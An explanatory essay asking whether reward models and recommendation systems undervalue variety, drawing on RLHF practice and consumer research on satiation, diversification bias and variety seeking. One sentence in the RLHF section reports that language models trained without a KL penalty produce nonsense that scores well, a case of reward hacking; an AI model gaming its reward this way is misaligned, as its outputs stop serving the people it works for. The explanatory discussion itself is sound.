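# Do learned models of human preference undervalue variety and novelty?

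## What is a learned model of preference, and how could it undervalue variety?

A learned model of preference is a computer model that predicts what people will choose, rate highly or approve of. Developers fit it to records of past judgements, called preference data, instead of writing down by hand what people like. Some of these models serve as reward models, which score a chatbot's answers or an image generator's pictures by predicting human approval. Developers then train the chatbot or image generator to produce output that scores well. Others are part of recommendation systems, which select the videos, songs, products or news stories that a person sees.

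People also like change, variety and surprise, at least some of the time. A system that relies on a learned model of preference may give that taste too little weight, and its outputs may then become more alike. This can happen for different reasons, sometimes even when the model represents people's preferences accurately.

### Gathering preference data

The preference data used to train chatbots most often consists of comparisons. A paid rater, or sometimes an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual variants. In some interfaces, raters use a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight points, which ruled out ties, but the developers still reduced each mark to A or B before training on it. In other interfaces,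 raters see a single answer and rate it from one to five, or give it a thumbs up or down. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures and records which one the user picks. Recommendation systems mostly record behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases and skips.

Nearly all of these records come from a person judging one or a few items at a single moment. A rater who prefers a rhyming poem about a goldfish has read that poem once. Nobody asks whether she would enjoy it again tomorrow, or what she would think of twenty poems in the same style.

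Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model on about 13,000 prompts with example answers and about 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked competing outputs. They wrote that the model followed the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. Language models have since taken over part of the judging, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often dependent on these artificial judges.

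### Turning choices into a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. The standard way to fit it uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

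Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. To fit the model, developers start from raters' choices and adjust the model until its predictions match them as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. A vote for A adds a penalty of 0.31, and a vote for B adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 vote for A, the total penalty is lowest when the difference between the scores is about 1.

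If we add an answer C with a score of 0, B should beat C 73 times in 100. A's score is 2 higher than C's, so A must beat C 88 times in 100. Real choices are less consistent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities decide different comparisons. The formula is still commonly used, including in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*.

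The inputs to the score matter most for variety. In the standard design, they are only a prompt and an answer. They don't include what the person read yesterday, what else is on offer or who the person is, unless the prompt mentions it.

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. All later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so developers normally add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model (most often the SFT version). *Open Problems and Fundamental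 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that without this penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense that scores well. The penalty also preserves some of the reference model's range of outputs.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, again with the reference model as the baseline. Post-training now also includes a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from human preferences.

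A recommendation system uses a similar model to predict the user's response to each item it could show, for example as the chance of a click or the expected minutes of viewing. The system combines these predictions into one score per item, sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. In this simplest form, two nearly identical videos get nearly identical scores, so if one reaches the top, the other will probably appear beside it.

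### What "variety" and "undervalue" mean

"Variety" can mean at least four things, and a system can provide one of them well but not another. Someone who wants ideas for dinner could care about any of them.

| Sense of variety | Example | Can one score per item express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time for one person | She had curry on Monday and wants something else on Tuesday | Only if the score also takes in what she had before |
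| A varied set shown at once | She wants five suggestions that are not five curries | Only if raters judge the set as a whole |
| Differences between people | She loves liver and her neighbour will not touch it | Only if the score takes in who is asking |
| Novelty of a single item | She finds a dish unlike anything in the usual cookbooks | Yes, provided that raters reward it |

The second row is a case of set-level value, which is the worth of a group or sequence of items taken together. This can differ from the sum of their separate scores. A fault at this level is easy to overlook because it does not appear in any one item. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives this as one reason sameness persists in generative models. Post-training often improves the default answer, while the loss of diversity shows only across many outputs. A rater who sees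 one pair at a time can't easily notice it.

Whether a model undervalues variety also depends on the standard of value, which could be what people choose, what they enjoy, or what they would endorse on reflection. These can differ. A music service might predict its listeners' choices perfectly and still undervalue variety as a source of enjoyment, if listeners choose familiar songs out of habit but would have enjoyed something else more. People may also choose variety that they do not enjoy. Endorsement on reflection is harder to observe than either choice or enjoyment, because it concerns what people would say about their own habits after thinking them over.

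Preference data bear most directly on choice, but comparisons record only which answer won, not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A always looks worth 1 to the evaluator, while option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%, because the evaluator overlooks its merits. B looks worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scores A higher. Unusual work that some readers love and most don't enjoy is in much the same position as B.

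### Four places where variety can get lost

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by stage: human feedback, the reward model, and the policy (the language model being trained). Separating the people who give feedback from the data they produce gives four places where the value of variety could be lost: people, data, model and optimiser. The same division works for recommendation systems.

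People's taste for variety may be weaker than critics suppose. If most people want the familiar most of the time, a system that keeps supplying it reflects their preferences accurately.

Preference data can miss tastes that people do have. Lambert also mentions that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while training treats every label as independent. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Selecting raters this way could leave fewer people with unusual tastes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) explains that if a data set omits who gave which label, it shows only the share of people who prefer one answer to another. Fifty people who firmly want A and fifty who firmly want B then leave the same record as a hundred who don't care and toss a coin.

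Even complete records do not help if the model cannot represent what they contain. A model that gives each response one score for everybody treats disagreement between raters as noise, so its scores follow the majority's taste. Such disagreement is common. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three well-known RLHF projects. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reports on seven reward models whose accuracy ranged from 59% to 84% on a general benchmark but only from 60% to 69% on a test of subjective, everyday requests. If three people in ten disagree with the majority on a typical question, we would expect a single score to reach a ceiling of roughly 70%, though these results do not rule out ordinary prediction error.

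The optimiser can also remove variety, even when the scores are right. In the earlier example, people prefer answer A to answer B by 73 to 27. A system that imitated their choices would give A 73% of the time, but one that maximises the score always gives A. Raheja and Pochhi state more generally that, with no KL penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer. Nobody in the example asked for this concentration, but it is sometimes what a user needs. Casper and colleagues point out that an assistant which is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. They contrast this with preferences about a whole distribution of outputs, such as a balance of men and women, which no single output can satisfy.

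The remedy depends on which of the four stages causes the problem. Recruiting more varied raters will do little if the optimiser then discards every answer except the majority's favourite. The stages also affect one another, because developers often collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs, and raters can then choose only among the answers that model produces. Casper and colleagues warn that errors in the reward model become difficult to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives.

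### A mind without boredom

The worry about variety predates chatbots among people who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans value. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a future shaped by almost all human values could still be worthless if a single crucial one were missing. His first example was boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagined that a mind with almost all human values but not this one would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience".

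Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind would not necessarily develop human-like boredom just because it has to avoid ruts. His argument rests on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Trying a new option takes resources, and a pure maximiser would do it only for the chance of finding something better to use later. It would explore for as long as that was worthwhile, then settle on the best option found so far and repeat it. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he argued that human boredom no longer works like this. Evolution may have produced it as a means of exploring, but people now want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. Superficial differences, such as slightly different pixel colours each time someone plays a video-game level, do not satisfy this desire. Some activities, such as breathing, can repeat for a lifetime without being a loss to anyone.

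This thought experiment concerns a hypothetical mind and is not evidence about any existing reward model, but the structure of the problem carries over. If a system scores each experience without regard to what came before and always picks the best, nothing in its scoring favors a different choice next time. A reader who commented on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that the mistake may be to assign a value to eating strawberries at all, when the thing to evaluate is a whole week with strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday.

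Other readers doubted that the taste is as general as Yudkowsky claimed. One objected that plenty of people can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and enjoy it, and that giving them ever more complex games instead would be a waste. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in the essay that he was describing how boredom should work in the long run, and that the boredom people actually feel probably responds to cruder cues, such as predictability, repetition and effort.

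## Do people want variety, or do they only choose it?

People switch between snacks, songs and meals more often than we would expect if they had a fixed list of favourites, but only some of this switching makes them happier. Consumer researchers have tried since the 1970s to work out which switching does, and several of their experiments suggest that people choose more variety than they later enjoy. If so, a learned model of preference could supply less variety than people ask for and still serve them well.

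### Why people switch

*A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) describes a woman who switched soft drinks four times in six days, but only once for variety. She had Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr Pepper on Wednesday because it was unusually cheap, 7-Up on Thursday for a change of pace, Pepsi on Friday because she couldn't get Coke, and club soda on Saturday to mix with her Scotch.

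McAlister and Pessemier (1982), in *Variety seeking behavior*, distinguished direct from derived variety in behaviour. Variety is direct when a person switches because she values the change itself, and derived when she switches for another reason, such as a low price, an empty shelf or a new use for the product. A recommendation system that logged this woman's week would record four switches, but the log would not show that the 7-Up was different from the rest.

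Satiation, the temporary fall in enjoyment of something after consuming it, is the simplest reason to want a change. Curiosity is another, since a person who always buys the same cheese won't find out whether she would like a different one better. Some people choose variety because they are unsure what they will want later, as when a shopper buys three flavours of yogurt so that at least one will suit her on Friday. And some choose it to influence how others see them, as when a diner avoids ordering what everyone else at the table has ordered. Kahn's *Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services* sorts the motives slightly differently, into three groups: satiation and the need for stimulation, changes in outside circumstances, and uncertainty about future tastes.

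Not all of these are a taste for variety in the strict sense. The thesis *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior* limits the term to people who value switching itself, and excludes those who switch for its later consequences. On that definition, the hedging shopper isn't seeking variety. If a shop could predict exactly what she would want on Friday, she would lose her reason for buying three flavours, while someone tired of strawberry would still want another flavour.

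In 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that change might be pleasant in its own right because people seek a moderate amount of stimulation. Wholly familiar things provide too little and wholly strange things too much, so liking rises with novelty up to a point and then falls. Someone may welcome an unfamiliar cuisine after a dull week but want familiar food after two weeks of travel. McAlister reviews experiments that fit this account reasonably well. People given a set of unfamiliar things first worked through them systematically and later alternated among a few favourites.

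### Satiation as a running stock

One tradition in marketing research attributed switching to chance when price and availability could not explain it. McAlister thought that much of this switching resulted from what people had recently consumed, and she built a model to show how.

The model describes each product by its attributes, such as sweetness or caffeine. When someone drinks a cola, its sweetness goes into a stock. The stock then drains away as the body processes the sugar or the memory fades, and McAlister assumed that half of it goes between one day and the next. Each person also has an ideal level for the stock. A drink's appeal depends on how close it would bring her to that level:

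appeal = −w × (stock + amount in the drink − ideal)²

The weight w is how important the attribute is to her. Appeal peaks at zero, when the drink brings the stock exactly to the ideal, and overshooting lowers it as much as falling short by the same amount. When a product has several attributes, the model adds up their contributions.

Suppose sweetness is the only attribute, with a weight of 1 and an ideal of 9. A cola contains 8 units of sweetness and soda water contains none. A woman starts with an empty stock and picks the more appealing drink each day.

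| Day | Stock left from before | Appeal of cola | Appeal of soda water | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −81 | Cola |
| 2 | 4 | −9 | −25 | Cola |
| 3 | 6 | −25 | −9 | Soda water |
| 4 | 3 | −4 | −36 | Cola |
| 5 | 5.5 | −20.25 | −12.25 | Soda water |

After the second cola her stock is 12, and by day 3 it has fallen to 6. A third cola would raise it to 14, five above her ideal, while soda water would leave it at 6, three below, so she chooses soda water. A day later the stock has fallen to 3, and she chooses cola again. Her weight and her ideal never change, so in one sense she has the same tastes all week.

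Because the stocks hold attributes rather than brands, switching to a brand with similar attributes does little good. Someone who has drunk Pepsi, Dr Pepper, RC Cola and another Pepsi has built up a large stock of caffeine. A Coke may then appeal to her less than it would after four lemon-lime drinks, although she has had no Coke in either case. An earlier model by Abel Jeuland kept a separate stock for each brand, so it gave Coke the same appeal in both cases.

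McAlister also worked out that an analyst who ignores the history gets the weight right but underestimates the ideal by exactly the size of the stock at that moment. For the woman in the table, the analyst would infer an ideal of 9 on day 1, 3 on day 3 and 6 on day 4. Averaging over the five days would give 5.3, and a model with that ideal would predict cola every day and count both glasses of soda water as errors. A reward model that takes in only a prompt and an answer is in much the same position as this analyst.

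To test the idea, McAlister had 36 business students report what they drank over 81 days and rank ten soft drinks at regular intervals. She fitted the model to the first 50 days and used it to predict choices in the last 30. It matched the rankings and predicted the choices better than two versions that ignored past drinks, even though she had picked the daily halving arbitrarily. The sample was small, and the diaries left out foods such as cake and fruit, which also added to the students' stock of sweetness.

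In this model, variety is good for people because they switch exactly when switching will please them more. Real people may not judge this as well, particularly when they have to decide ahead of time.

### Choosing too much in advance

In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson had people choose three snacks to eat on three different days. Some chose all three at the start and others chose one each day. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day.

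Read and Loewenstein set out to explain the gap in *Diversification Bias* (1995). They let 378 students in weekly classes choose from six snacks and got a similar result. Of the students who chose in advance, 45% picked three different snacks, compared with 8% of those who chose week by week. The gap alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Choosing variety in advance might be a sensible response to uncertainty, or the weekly choosers might have wanted variety but lost track of what they'd had. Read and Loewenstein tested each possibility with an additional group of students.

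| Innocent explanation | Change to the experiment | Share picking three different snacks |
|---|---|---|
| Advance choosers hedge because they don't know which snacks they like | They tasted all six before choosing | 46% |
| Advance choosers want to learn about the snacks | They knew they would get samples of all six straight after choosing | 34% |
| Weekly choosers forget their earlier choices | They knew about all three choices and could see the earlier ones | 16% |

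None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the amount of variety. Read and Loewenstein also rejected the idea that picking several different things is quicker, because people in two further experiments chose faster when all their items had to be the same. Each group had only 41 to 56 students, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The tasting test also doesn't fully rule out hedging, since a student can't learn from tasting a snack today what he will want in two weeks.

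The students' later wishes are better evidence of a mistake. On the second and third days, the researchers asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted to change at least once, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety than they had picked. Random changes of mind among six snacks would mostly have increased variety. The students couldn't swap snacks, so they had little to gain by admitting that they had chosen badly.

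However, fewer than half of the day-by-day choosers took the same snack all three times. Another group chose a first snack and then predicted their next two choices. They predicted an intermediate amount of variety and later chose about the same amount, with 31% ending up with three different snacks. They may have known themselves fairly well, but Read and Loewenstein suspected that they had used their predictions as a plan. If so, asking people how much variety they will want can change how much they choose.

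Read and Loewenstein proposed two causes. One, which they called time contraction, is that people planning ahead treat a long gap as if it were short. Eating three Snickers bars in a row is unpleasant, and a student who imagines doing so will avoid choosing three, forgetting that he will have a week between them to recover. An earlier experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell fits this explanation. People ate yogurt while listening to the same music on seven consecutive days. They expected to like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more, and the music lost less of its appeal than they had predicted.

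The order of the snacks also fits this explanation. Among students who chose two of one snack and one of another, 65% of advance choosers put the odd one in the middle, as if to take a break from their favourite, compared with only 28% of weekly choosers. A more direct test failed at first. Students who first imagined getting all three snacks at once still chose plenty of variety for the weekly classes. Read and Loewenstein suspected that the imagined choice had anchored the real one.

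They ran another study with 122 graduate students, who made hypothetical snack choices for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Students who considered weeks first chose three different snacks 43% of the time, about as often as students considering days. But among those who had just chosen for consecutive days, only 26% chose three different snacks for the weeks. People seem to know that a week is long enough for them to want the same snack again, but they seem to use that knowledge only when something draws their attention to the gap between snacks. A version with real snacks and 61 students found a difference in the same direction, though it could have been due to chance.

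The second cause is choice bracketing, which means that people choose differently when they pick several things together than when they pick them one at a time. On Halloween in 1993, trick-or-treaters visited two neighbouring houses that offered Milky Way and Three Musketeers bars. Thirteen children could take two bars at one house, and all of them took one of each. Another 25 could take one bar at each house, and 12 of them took two different bars. The houses were less than a minute apart and both groups went home with two bars, so neither satiation nor a long delay can explain the difference. The effect was large, but the experiment included only 38 children.

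Bracketing can bias preference data. If raters judge whole sets so that researchers can learn the value of variety, they may diversify simply because the items arrive together. Their answers would then exaggerate how much variety they want when they use the items one by one. Read and other colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Which Is Better* (2001), in which people chose audio tracks to hear one after another and then evaluated them. People liked the low-variety sets most, yet they were more likely to pick high-variety sets when choosing everything at once.

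Recent replications support bracketing better than they support the particular claim about variety. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven studies with 896 Americans, after a journal had accepted their plan, and found support for all but the one on repeated bets. In one of the six supported studies, people imagined a week at a hotel with free, high-calorie bread puddings. They ordered fewer when they planned all seven days together than when they planned the weekdays and weekend separately. Wong and Feldman didn't repeat Simonson's experiment or those with the students and trick-or-treaters, because they classed them as field experiments.

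A related claim is that people spread their choices over whatever groups a menu is divided into. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, accepted this in general but could not reliably reproduce it with one of the original set-ups, which grouped the options only by how they looked. Some of the variety in people's choices probably comes from the menu's layout, but not every layout has this effect.

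### Songs that people liked less

Most of the snack experiments measured what people chose, and took their later wishes as a sign of what they would have enjoyed. In *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999) also measured enjoyment during the experience. They found that people switched to other options even though they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. They found no sign that a weaker option made the favourite more enjoyable by contrast. But in three of the studies, people rated varied sequences higher in retrospect, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time.

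In one of their experiments, 59 people rated 12 popular songs and then chose what to hear on 20 occasions, scoring each song out of 100 after listening. The menu had three songs for ten of the choices and six for the other ten. The longer menu had three comparable songs plus three that the person was known to like less. The researchers expected nobody to pick the less-liked songs.

When the menu included three extra songs, people picked them 23% of the time, and the best song's share of choices fell from 50% to 35%. Listeners rated the best song at about 82 points and the extra songs between 19 and 29. Weighting the ratings by how often people chose each song gives an average of about 67 for the short menu and 59 for the long one. So people enjoyed the session less with the longer menu, even though the better songs were all still available.

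Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, reanalysed these data and agreed that the longer menu lowered total enjoyment, but disputed that people had been seeking variety. In their analysis, the more often people had played a song, the more likely they were to play it again, even though their enjoyment of it began to fall after about the second hearing. This pattern looks like inertia, and Brown and Feinberg suggested that the weaker songs had distracted people from their favourites.

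The evidence for inertia is incomplete because the analysis accounted for whether a song was the best on the menu, but not for how much each person liked the others. Someone who loved her second-ranked song and kept playing it would appear to be acting out of habit. The distraction theory still deserves attention because, if it is right, a system fitted to these choices could learn a taste for variety that the listeners never had.

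Brown and Feinberg also found a benefit of the longer menu. People rated only the songs they chose, and the longer menu changed which songs they chose, so Brown and Feinberg applied a statistical correction for selection. After the correction, a song chosen from six scored about 12 points higher than the same song chosen from three. Without it, the averages for the top three songs differed by only 1 to 4 points, and a conventional test found no significant effect. The gain therefore depends heavily on the assumptions behind the correction. If it is real, people enjoy a song more when they have extra songs to choose from, even though they would be better off not choosing the extra ones.

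### Breaks between repeats

Another experiment by Ratner and colleagues seems to show the opposite. People heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and by about the sixth time they were enjoying it much less. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) suggests that the pace explains the disagreement. Satiation wears off, so variety should matter most when people have no time to recover between repetitions.

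In one study, 106 people listened to music nine times. Some heard their favourite song every time and others heard a random mix of their top three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played back to back, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a one-minute break between songs. Ratings during and after the session agreed, so the study did not show the bias towards variety in memory that Ratner and colleagues had found.

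In a second experiment, 70 students picked ten pieces of classical music, either all in advance or one at a time. With two-minute breaks between pieces, those who chose in advance picked more variety and enjoyed their music less. Without breaks, the two groups picked similar amounts of variety and enjoyed the music about equally. The pattern was broadly similar for photographs. Students who planned a slideshow picked the same amount of variety whether the pictures would come back to back or 90 seconds apart, while students who chose one picture at a time picked less variety when the breaks were longer. The result for variety was statistically weak, but the difference in enjoyment was clearer.

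A one-minute break won't be enough for everything. Galak and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which people ate the same pasta with curry meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and still grew tired of it. They also note that repetition can increase liking, as with the yogurt in Kahneman and Snell's study, and that habits such as morning coffee may involve no wish for variety. The useful finding is that people underestimate the effect of a break. In *Slow Down! Insensitivity to Rate of Consumption Leads to Avoidable Satiation* (2013), the same three researchers reported that people who set their own pace with snacks and video games consumed them too fast and tired of them sooner than necessary. Some of them might have been better off with a pause than with something new.

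People may also underestimate how much they will enjoy a repeat. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 people. In the first three, everyone went through a museum exhibit, a film or a video game once. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy it a second time, while others repeated it. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the predictors expected, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time.

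O'Brien argues that people underestimate repeats because they come away feeling they have seen everything, and don't realise how much they missed. Two findings fit this explanation: the error varied with the complexity of the material, and people who repeated an experience reported discovering new things in it. In the last two studies, people accepted a cost to avoid a repeat that they would have enjoyed at least as much as the new alternative. O'Brien said in The Citizen's *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds* that the novel option is often better, but that people overlook how good a repeat can be and how little it may cost.

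A system that measures variety by the number of different titles would not count any novelty in a second viewing of a rich film, which can be considerable. It would also count a new film with a stale plot as variety, even though such a film can contain very little that is new.

### What should a preference model learn from?

A music service could train its model on playlists that listeners made in advance, their choices of the next song, ratings they gave during a song, or ratings they gave at the end of the evening. The model would learn to favor a different amount of variety from each kind of data.

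A model trained on the advance playlists would probably supply too much variety, at least for people who listen with breaks. The students in Galak and colleagues' experiments did better when they chose as they went along, which favours using the song-by-song choices that a service already logs. Yet Ratner and colleagues' listeners also chose as they went along, and they still picked songs that they scored below 20. "What people choose" is therefore too vague a standard unless the designer specifies when they choose and from which options.

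Ratings given during an experience come closest to measuring what it is worth at the time, but they need to be paired with a record of what the person experienced beforehand. A model fitted to first-time ratings would learn that a favourite song is worth 82 points, but not what the tenth play in a row is worth. The usual comparisons of chatbot answers have the same weakness.

How people remember an experience also matters, because they decide what to go back to based on what they remember. Someone might reasonably prefer a varied holiday that she will remember fondly to a repetitive one that was slightly more pleasant hour by hour. But Read and Loewenstein describe work by Kahneman and colleagues in which people's overall ratings of pleasant and painful episodes depended little on how long the episodes had lasted. Galak and colleagues' results also suggest that memory does not always favour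 variety. *Unexpected Nostalgia for Routines* (2024) deals with people who look back fondly on their routines. A music service trained on end-of-evening ratings might learn to include songs that listeners dislike while they are playing but that improve their memory of the evening.

None of these records settles what people would endorse on reflection. Choosing several things at once can bias people's choice of snacks, but it can improve their judgement elsewhere. Read and Loewenstein point out that a varied diet and a mixture of exercise are good for people whether or not they want them on the day. Someone who plans a week's meals in one go may choose more variety than she will feel like eating, and may be glad she did. Similarly, a smoker can make a better choice by setting a policy for the year than by deciding one cigarette at a time.

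Designers face an extra risk because they choose for other people. Read and Loewenstein describe a party host who bought several kinds of good beer. The guests quickly finished one brand, also the host's favourite, and left a large supply of the others. This is only an anecdote, but designers who add variety to a service because they assume users want it could make the same error.

The snack results don't carry over to everything people ask of a recommendation system or a chatbot. A second Snickers bar is still worth eating, but a second copy of the same idea is worth nothing to someone collecting ideas for a story, even if she isn't tired of the first. Pace matters as well. In Galak and colleagues' study, variety did better when songs were played back to back, and the favourite did better when they were spaced out. Ten poems in one sitting are closer to the back-to-back songs, and one poem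 a week is closer to the spaced ones.

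## Can a model fitted to choices tell a taste for variety from noise?

Someone who wants a change and someone who keeps making mistakes can leave the same record of choices. To tell them apart, a model needs data on who made each choice and in what order, and the comparisons used to train reward models usually leave out both. Consumer researchers and economists have had fuller records for decades, and they still disagree about how much switching is random.

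### A fixed score and an error term

People often give different answers when someone asks them the same question twice. The standard explanation in economics is random utility. Each option has a fixed score for a person, and an error term shifts the scores a little at every choice. She picks A over B when

s(A) + error(A) > s(B) + error(B)

The errors rarely change the outcome if A's score is far above B's, but they often do if the scores are close. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, trace the idea to a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose errors follow the normal bell curve. If the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly the chance of choosing A. So a reward model has an error term built in, even though developers never write one down. The term covers everything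 that affects a choice but isn't in the score, such as a slip of the finger, a bad mood or a wish for something different from last time.

In marketing, the main advocate of randomness was Frank Bass. In 1972 he and two colleagues found that people chose their self-declared favourite soft drink only about half the time, as Feinberg, Kahn and McAlister recall in *Market Share Response When Consumers Seek Variety* (1992). Bass and his colleagues suggested variety seeking as an important reason. But two years later Bass argued that brand choice is "substantially stochastic", and presented a general theory of random preference that agreed well with data on brand switching. On this view, an analyst can predict what share of a large group will buy each brand, but has little hope of predicting one buyer's next purchase.

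### What the order of choices adds

Suppose a person chooses A, A, B and keeps repeating that sequence. She picks A two-thirds of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices puts A's score above B's by ln 2, or about 0.69. A system that always serves the higher-scoring item will give her A every time. If the system instead draws at random, with a two-thirds chance of A each time, it will match her proportions on average. But on any three consecutive occasions, it has a chance of 8/27, or about 30%, of serving A all three times, a run she never chose.

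A model that takes her earlier choices as input can predict better. The table shows what it could learn from a long record of them. The last column gives the penalty used to fit reward models, and a lower penalty means better predictions.

| What the model takes in | What it learns | Chance of A three times running | Chance of B twice running | Average penalty per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier choices | A two-thirds of the time | 30% | 11% | 0.64 |
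| The last choice | Always A after B, and A half the time after A | 17% | 0 | 0.46 |
| The last two choices | B after two As, otherwise A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no history as input, the model has a penalty of 0.64 that more data won't reduce, and an analyst would naturally call this noise. The woman's last choice alone is enough to show that she never wants B twice running, but it takes her last two to recover the whole pattern. Although she hasn't changed, the noise is gone once the model has those two choices as input.

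Suppose someone stores her six choices without their order, as developers usually do with preference data. The file contains "A beat B" four times and "B beat A" twice. Fifteen sequences would produce this file, including one in which she chose A four times and then switched to B for the last two. No model, however large, can recover the pattern from the file. In chatbot training there is often no sequence to recover, because each comparison tends to involve a new prompt and many raters share the work. Recommendation systems more often preserve the sequence, because their logs usually record the time of each choice and the account that made it.

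### Looking for variety in purchase records

If Bass was right, a buyer's last purchase should not help predict her next one once we know the share of her purchases that goes to each brand, a pattern statisticians call zero-order choice. In *An Investigation into the Order of the Brand Choice Process*, Bass, Givon and colleagues (1984) tested this on the purchase histories of individual families. For each of the nine packaged goods in the panel data, and for soft drinks in an experiment, most buyers whose habits did not drift over time had histories consistent with zero-order choice.

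"Consistent with" is a weak result, however, because these tests can easily miss a taste for variety. One reason is that a family's record mixes several people's choices. Suppose every member of a household strictly alternates between two cereals, and chance decides who buys next. Someone living alone never buys the same cereal twice in a row. In a household of two, 25% of purchases repeat the last brand. In a household of four, 37.5% do, and in a very large one the figure approaches 50%, as if the family were tossing a coin. *Analyzing household brand switching* (1994) extends an earlier proof that household choice approaches zero-order choice as the household grows, even when each member's choice depends on their previous one. A shared streaming account would have the same problem.

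Short histories are another reason. To see how much they matter, we need a model that puts a number on variety seeking. Feinberg and colleagues use one that James Lattin and McAlister published in 1985. Each brand has an underlying share, which is how often the person would choose it if her last choice had no influence. V is her intensity of variety seeking. It runs from 0, when she ignores what she just had, to 1, when the features she just had are worth nothing to her. For two brands with no features in common, where a is the underlying share of A:

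P(A right after A) = (1 − V) × a / (1 − V × a)

P(A right after B) = a / (1 − V × (1 − a))

Someone with an underlying share of 80% for A and a V of 0.5 repeats A 67% of the time and returns to A from B 89% of the time. Over the long run she chooses A 73% of the time, so her totals understate how much she likes it. Another person, with an underlying share of 73% and no taste for variety, would produce the same totals. The two differ only in the order of their choices, and we would need roughly 140 choices from the first person to have an 80% chance of detecting her taste for variety at the 5% significance level. In a simulation study, *Inferring the Order of the Choice Process Using Consumer Purchase Histories* found that the power of one common test depends on the length of the history, the true pattern of choice and how lopsided the buyer's preferences are.

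Like the satiation model, the full Lattin–McAlister model allows for the features that brands share. Givon (1984), in *Variety Seeking Through Brand Switching*, had already built a simpler model that left out similarity between brands. It measured variety seeking separately for each consumer, and Givon applied it to panel data on 28 products. Fitting each person or household separately is important because pooling people can create the appearance of habit. Suppose half of a group choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, and nobody's choices depend on the last one. A's overall share is 50%, but someone who has just chosen A will choose it again 82% of the time. An analyst who pooled the data would conclude that people like repetition. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, make the general point that choices can seem to depend on history only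 because past choices reveal hidden tastes that persist.

Trivedi, Bass and Rao published *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* ten years after Givon's work. In their model, a person's desire for variety can change from one purchase to the next. The model contains simpler ones as special cases, including zero-order choice and a fixed taste for variety, so a researcher can test whether the extra parts improve the fit. They also showed that it is equivalent to a random-utility model in which a brand's appeal depends partly on how its attributes compare with those of the brand bought last. A random-utility model can therefore represent a taste for variety, as long as its score takes the previous choice into account.

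Bass worked on both the theory of random choice and a model of variety seeking. The two are compatible because a person's wish for a change can be real and systematic even if its timing is unpredictable. The woman with a V of 0.5 has a definite taste for variety, but nobody could say for certain what she will buy next.

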